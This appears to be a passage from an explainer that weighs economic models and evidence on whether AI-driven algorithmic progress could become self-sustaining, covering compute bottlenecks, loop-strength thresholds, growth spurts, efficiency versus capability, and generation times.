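In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses *r* differently, for the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r, which equals 1 + λ − β in this model. Both definitions have a threshold of 1, but their values can differ elsewhere. In the last column of the table, *r* is 2 by the usual definition and 1.5 by Ord's.

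### Whether experiments would hold researchers back

The calculation so far assumes that AI researchers need only the compute they run on, but they also need compute for experiments. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Researchers can substitute for experiment compute by designing experiments more carefully or choosing them better. Research effort and experiment compute are complements if testing ideas takes large runs however clever the researchers are.

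Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here is what happens to research output when labour increases, experiment compute stays the same, and the two start with equal weights:

| Increase in labour | Output if σ = 0.5 (complements) | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
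| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for runaway growth when AI can replace human researchers and compute is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, *r* only has to be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to be above 1 divided by labour's weight. With equal weights, the threshold is 2.
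- If σ is below 1, growth runs away only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. If compute becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a company with a σ of 2 should increase its compute per researcher by about 20 percent.

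Whitfill and Wu first estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies bought far more of it per employee. But a bigger frontier model also needs bigger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that counts how many experiments near the size of the frontier model a company can afford. This version gives an estimate of −0.10. σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

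The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. The data contain only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, but the second version depends on measuring that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 that implies a ratio closer to nine to one. Assuming the wrong ratio could bias the results only if the true ratio changed over the years.

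If the second version is right, better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and final training runs by the same proportion. To remove it, researchers would have to get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. A company that can trust experiments at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. Chan and colleagues think such predictions could improve, but it isn't clear by how much.

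### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop without specifying exactly how labour and compute combine. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 percent, and multiply the elasticities of a loop's links to find its strength. For example, if a loop has two links with elasticities of 2 and 0.4, a 1 percent gain comes back as 0.8 percent, and the gains shrink with each pass.

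Their loop has three links:

1. **Better algorithms make AI more capable.** Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e (about 2.72) adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
2. **More capable AI adds to research effort.** Hardly any direct evidence exists on how much.
3. **More research effort produces better algorithms.** They set the returns to research at 1.

The loop keeps accelerating on its own if 6.5 × (effect of one ECI point on research effort) × 1 is greater than 1. One ECI point therefore has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

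The same threshold is easier to picture over a year. In this calibration, research effort triples each year and better algorithms add about seven points. For the loop to keep going alone, those seven points would have to triple research effort without any new staff or chips. (This works out at 17 percent per point when the gains compound one point at a time. The paper's 15 percent is the logarithmic version of the same number.)

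Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Later, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. If research effort really rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent, well below the threshold.

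The fourfold figure is probably too high. The table applies the same calculation to two lower estimates from the earlier discussion of researchers' productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues did not do:

| Gain in researchers' output over 16 points | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff survey) | 9% |
| 2.5 times (Kwa) | 6% |
| 1.55 times (Greenblatt, for Redwood Research) | 3% |

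Even these figures may be too high, because labour is only part of research effort. If labour counts for half, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which is a gain of about 4 percent per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. If the returns to research are 2 instead of 1, the threshold halves and the 9 percent estimate exceeds it. If they are 0.7, the threshold rises to 22 percent. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

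### The effect of the latest models

Even if 9 percent is correct as an average, the newest models could have a much larger effect. Improving an AI adds nothing to research while it is still too unreliable to use, but then a few more points can make it useful for many jobs at once. Suppose output rose by 10 percent in total over the first eight of the 16 points and 3.6-fold over the last eight. The average would still be 9 percent per point, but the effect over the last eight would be about 17.5 percent per point, just above the threshold. This split is hypothetical, since nobody has published the real figures. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect to be growing, and point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

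Anthropic has since released a more detailed measure, for which it sorted its model research into 378 types of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Chan and colleagues report that the weighted share AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

A rough calculation, which is new here, shows what this could mean for the threshold. It assumes that automated work takes no staff time, that staff spread themselves over the remaining work, and that the ECI rises by six points every five months, close to its recent pace. The last two rows suppose that automation continues at the same rate:

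| Share of work AI does alone | Increase in research output | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 26% | 1.3 times | 5% |
| From 26% to 51% | 1.5 times | 7% |
| From 51% to 76% | 2.0 times | 13% |

The August figure is therefore consistent with a loop that is still too weak to keep accelerating. But equal steps in automation have a growing effect, because each one removes a larger fraction of the work that people still do. The next step of the same size would take the loop past the threshold. Automation may not continue at this rate, since the remaining tasks are probably the hardest, and limited compute for experiments could also hold back progress. However, the calculation leaves out AI help with work that people still supervise closely, and including it would raise the gains.

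The November evidence from Anthropic is harder to use. METR found that progress there was about twice as fast as before, but the company's staff and chips were growing too, so the faster pace doesn't show that the loop could speed up without them. Cotra's argument suggests that researchers may have become ten times as productive. If the gain rose from Kwa's 2.5-fold to tenfold in five months, another new calculation puts the increase at 26 percent per ECI point if the ECI rose six points, and 12 percent if it rose 12. If labour makes up half of research effort, the figures fall to 12 and 6 percent. Only one of these four figures is above 17 percent, and it depends on a tenfold gain that the public evidence doesn't establish.

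Income can also strengthen the loop, because more capable AI earns more money, which companies can spend on chips and data. The strengths of the research and income loops add together. At 9 percent per point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6, so income loops would need to supply the other 0.4 for improvement to keep accelerating. Income loops are slower, because data centres and power supplies take years to build. But they may start before the income arrives, because investors fund much of AI companies' spending in expectation of it.

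### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

A self-improvement loop can accelerate even if AI gets better only at the skills needed to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Progress could become extremely fast in software, mathematics and other subjects where a computer can check the answers, while AI remains mediocre at messier work and has little effect on economic growth. The narrow system might then discover something more widely useful, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

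Acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, 50 for one process that AI can improve and 50 for another that it can't:

- If AI makes the first process ten times as efficient, the run takes 55 units, a 1.8-fold gain.
- If AI makes it 100 times as efficient, the run takes 50.5 units, a gain of 1.98-fold.
- No further improvement to the first process can bring the total gain to more than twofold.

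Progress would speed up sharply and then stall unless AI also began to improve the second process. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to test, such as making finished models run faster, and less with work that takes many, such as designing a new architecture.

Some evidence of early stalling comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible. METR compared what agents and people achieve for a given amount of money. People's labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent speedup. An agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent's result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about agents in general.

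Cunningham compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly takes all the apples it can reach, and extra copies of it can't reach any higher. A more capable model can, so progress hasn't necessarily ended when an agent stalls. But for the loop to continue, the improvements within the agent's reach must be enough to produce that more capable model.

Self-improvement could also stall if compute stopped growing, because many improvements help only in larger training runs. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found so many of these improvements because compute was growing. With fixed compute, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

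### Efficiency and capability

In Jones's model, enough weak AI researchers are equal to a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates the problem with an example. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

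Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that are complements, and separates two kinds of progress. In this model, capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough:

- **Efficiency alone isn't enough.** If AI can do half the tasks, people are still needed for the other half. With the values Tadepalli uses, even infinitely fast AI would make research only about six times as productive.
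- **Capability alone isn't enough.** Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of another 1,000. If AI learns more tasks but gets no more efficient, the company has to spread the same compute over more of them, and total output never exceeds that of 2,000 researchers.

Each kind of progress has its own returns to research, and the lower of the two determines whether the loop accelerates. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been improving about 2.51-fold a year while research labour has grown about 2.36-fold, which gives:

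efficiency returns = log(2.51) / log(2.36) ≈ 1.07

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 METR test tasks to calculate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Less than half of the growth in time horizons counts as software progress, since the rest came from more training compute. The estimate for capability returns is 3.45, far above the threshold.

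Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible values for the inputs:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49 percent depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of the runs. Acceleration occurred in 85 percent of the runs in the top fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the bottom fifth.

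METR's latest time horizons make little difference, because efficiency is still the limit. If horizons double every 3.6 months instead of Tadepalli's 131 days, capability returns rise from about 3.5 to 4.1. New evidence on efficiency would matter much more. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, and competition also affects prices. If better software alone accounted for a ninefold fall, efficiency returns would be about 2.6.

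The result for capability seems less secure than the numbers alone would indicate, because it assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes a person. On that assumption, a model that can do 20-hour programming tasks can also do a 20-hour task of choosing research directions. Models' weak results on judgement are evidence against this. If a few kinds of judgement prove hard to automate, capability could be the limit after all.

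The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both returns were high. But the model could also underestimate acceleration, because it counts better-than-human performance at a task only as greater efficiency. It therefore leaves out AI systems whose research ideas are better than any person's, which might speed up progress much more than extra copies would.

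### How long each round takes

All of these models assume that an improvement starts helping with research as soon as it exists, but someone first has to design, train and test the improved system. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling regularly, and Solomonoff imagined AI researchers taking over the work that made this happen. Twice the computing speed would make them work twice as fast, so each doubling would take half as long as the last. If the first took two years, the total time would be:

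2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would take place within four years. If each round took at least three months, this could not happen:

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 years | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 years | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times |
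| 5 years | – | 512 times |

Ord's theorem gives the general rule. A system's capability becomes infinite in finite time only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period.
2. The gains add up without limit.

For intelligence to grow without limit in a finite time, the rounds of improvement must shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into that time. If they take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Larger gains per round can't make up for this, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. If infinitely many rounds do fit, even small gains are enough, provided they don't shrink too fast.

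In practice, generation times almost certainly have a minimum. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but a loop that changes only the scaffold would soon run out of improvements. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and new chip-making equipment can take decades. Two methods mentioned by Chan and colleagues could shorten the wait but not eliminate it: improving an existing model after its main training run, and making training more efficient so that a run of the same quality finishes sooner.

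Very fast growth remains possible all the same. Suppose each round takes exactly three months and adds the square of the current capability, starting from 1 on some scale:

1 → 2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806 → 3,263,442

Capability passes three million after 15 months without ever becoming infinite. Growth this fast would soon run into some other limit, such as the best performance that the available chips or data allow. Ord thinks growth is more likely to go through several phases. It would start at the pace set by human researchers, speed up as AI shortens each round, settle at a much faster steady rate when the rounds can't get any shorter, and level off as improvements run out.

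Measurements during the second phase would not show how far the process could go. Suppose capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. This pattern could continue indefinitely without capability ever becoming infinite, although in the simplest models, growth rates that keep rising with capability do lead to infinity. Passing Cunningham and colleagues' threshold would show that AI companies' progress was feeding on itself at that point, but not how long this would last. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, which would help show how much faster the loop could get.

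Self-improvement could also transform the field without continuing to accelerate. If AI made progress ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.
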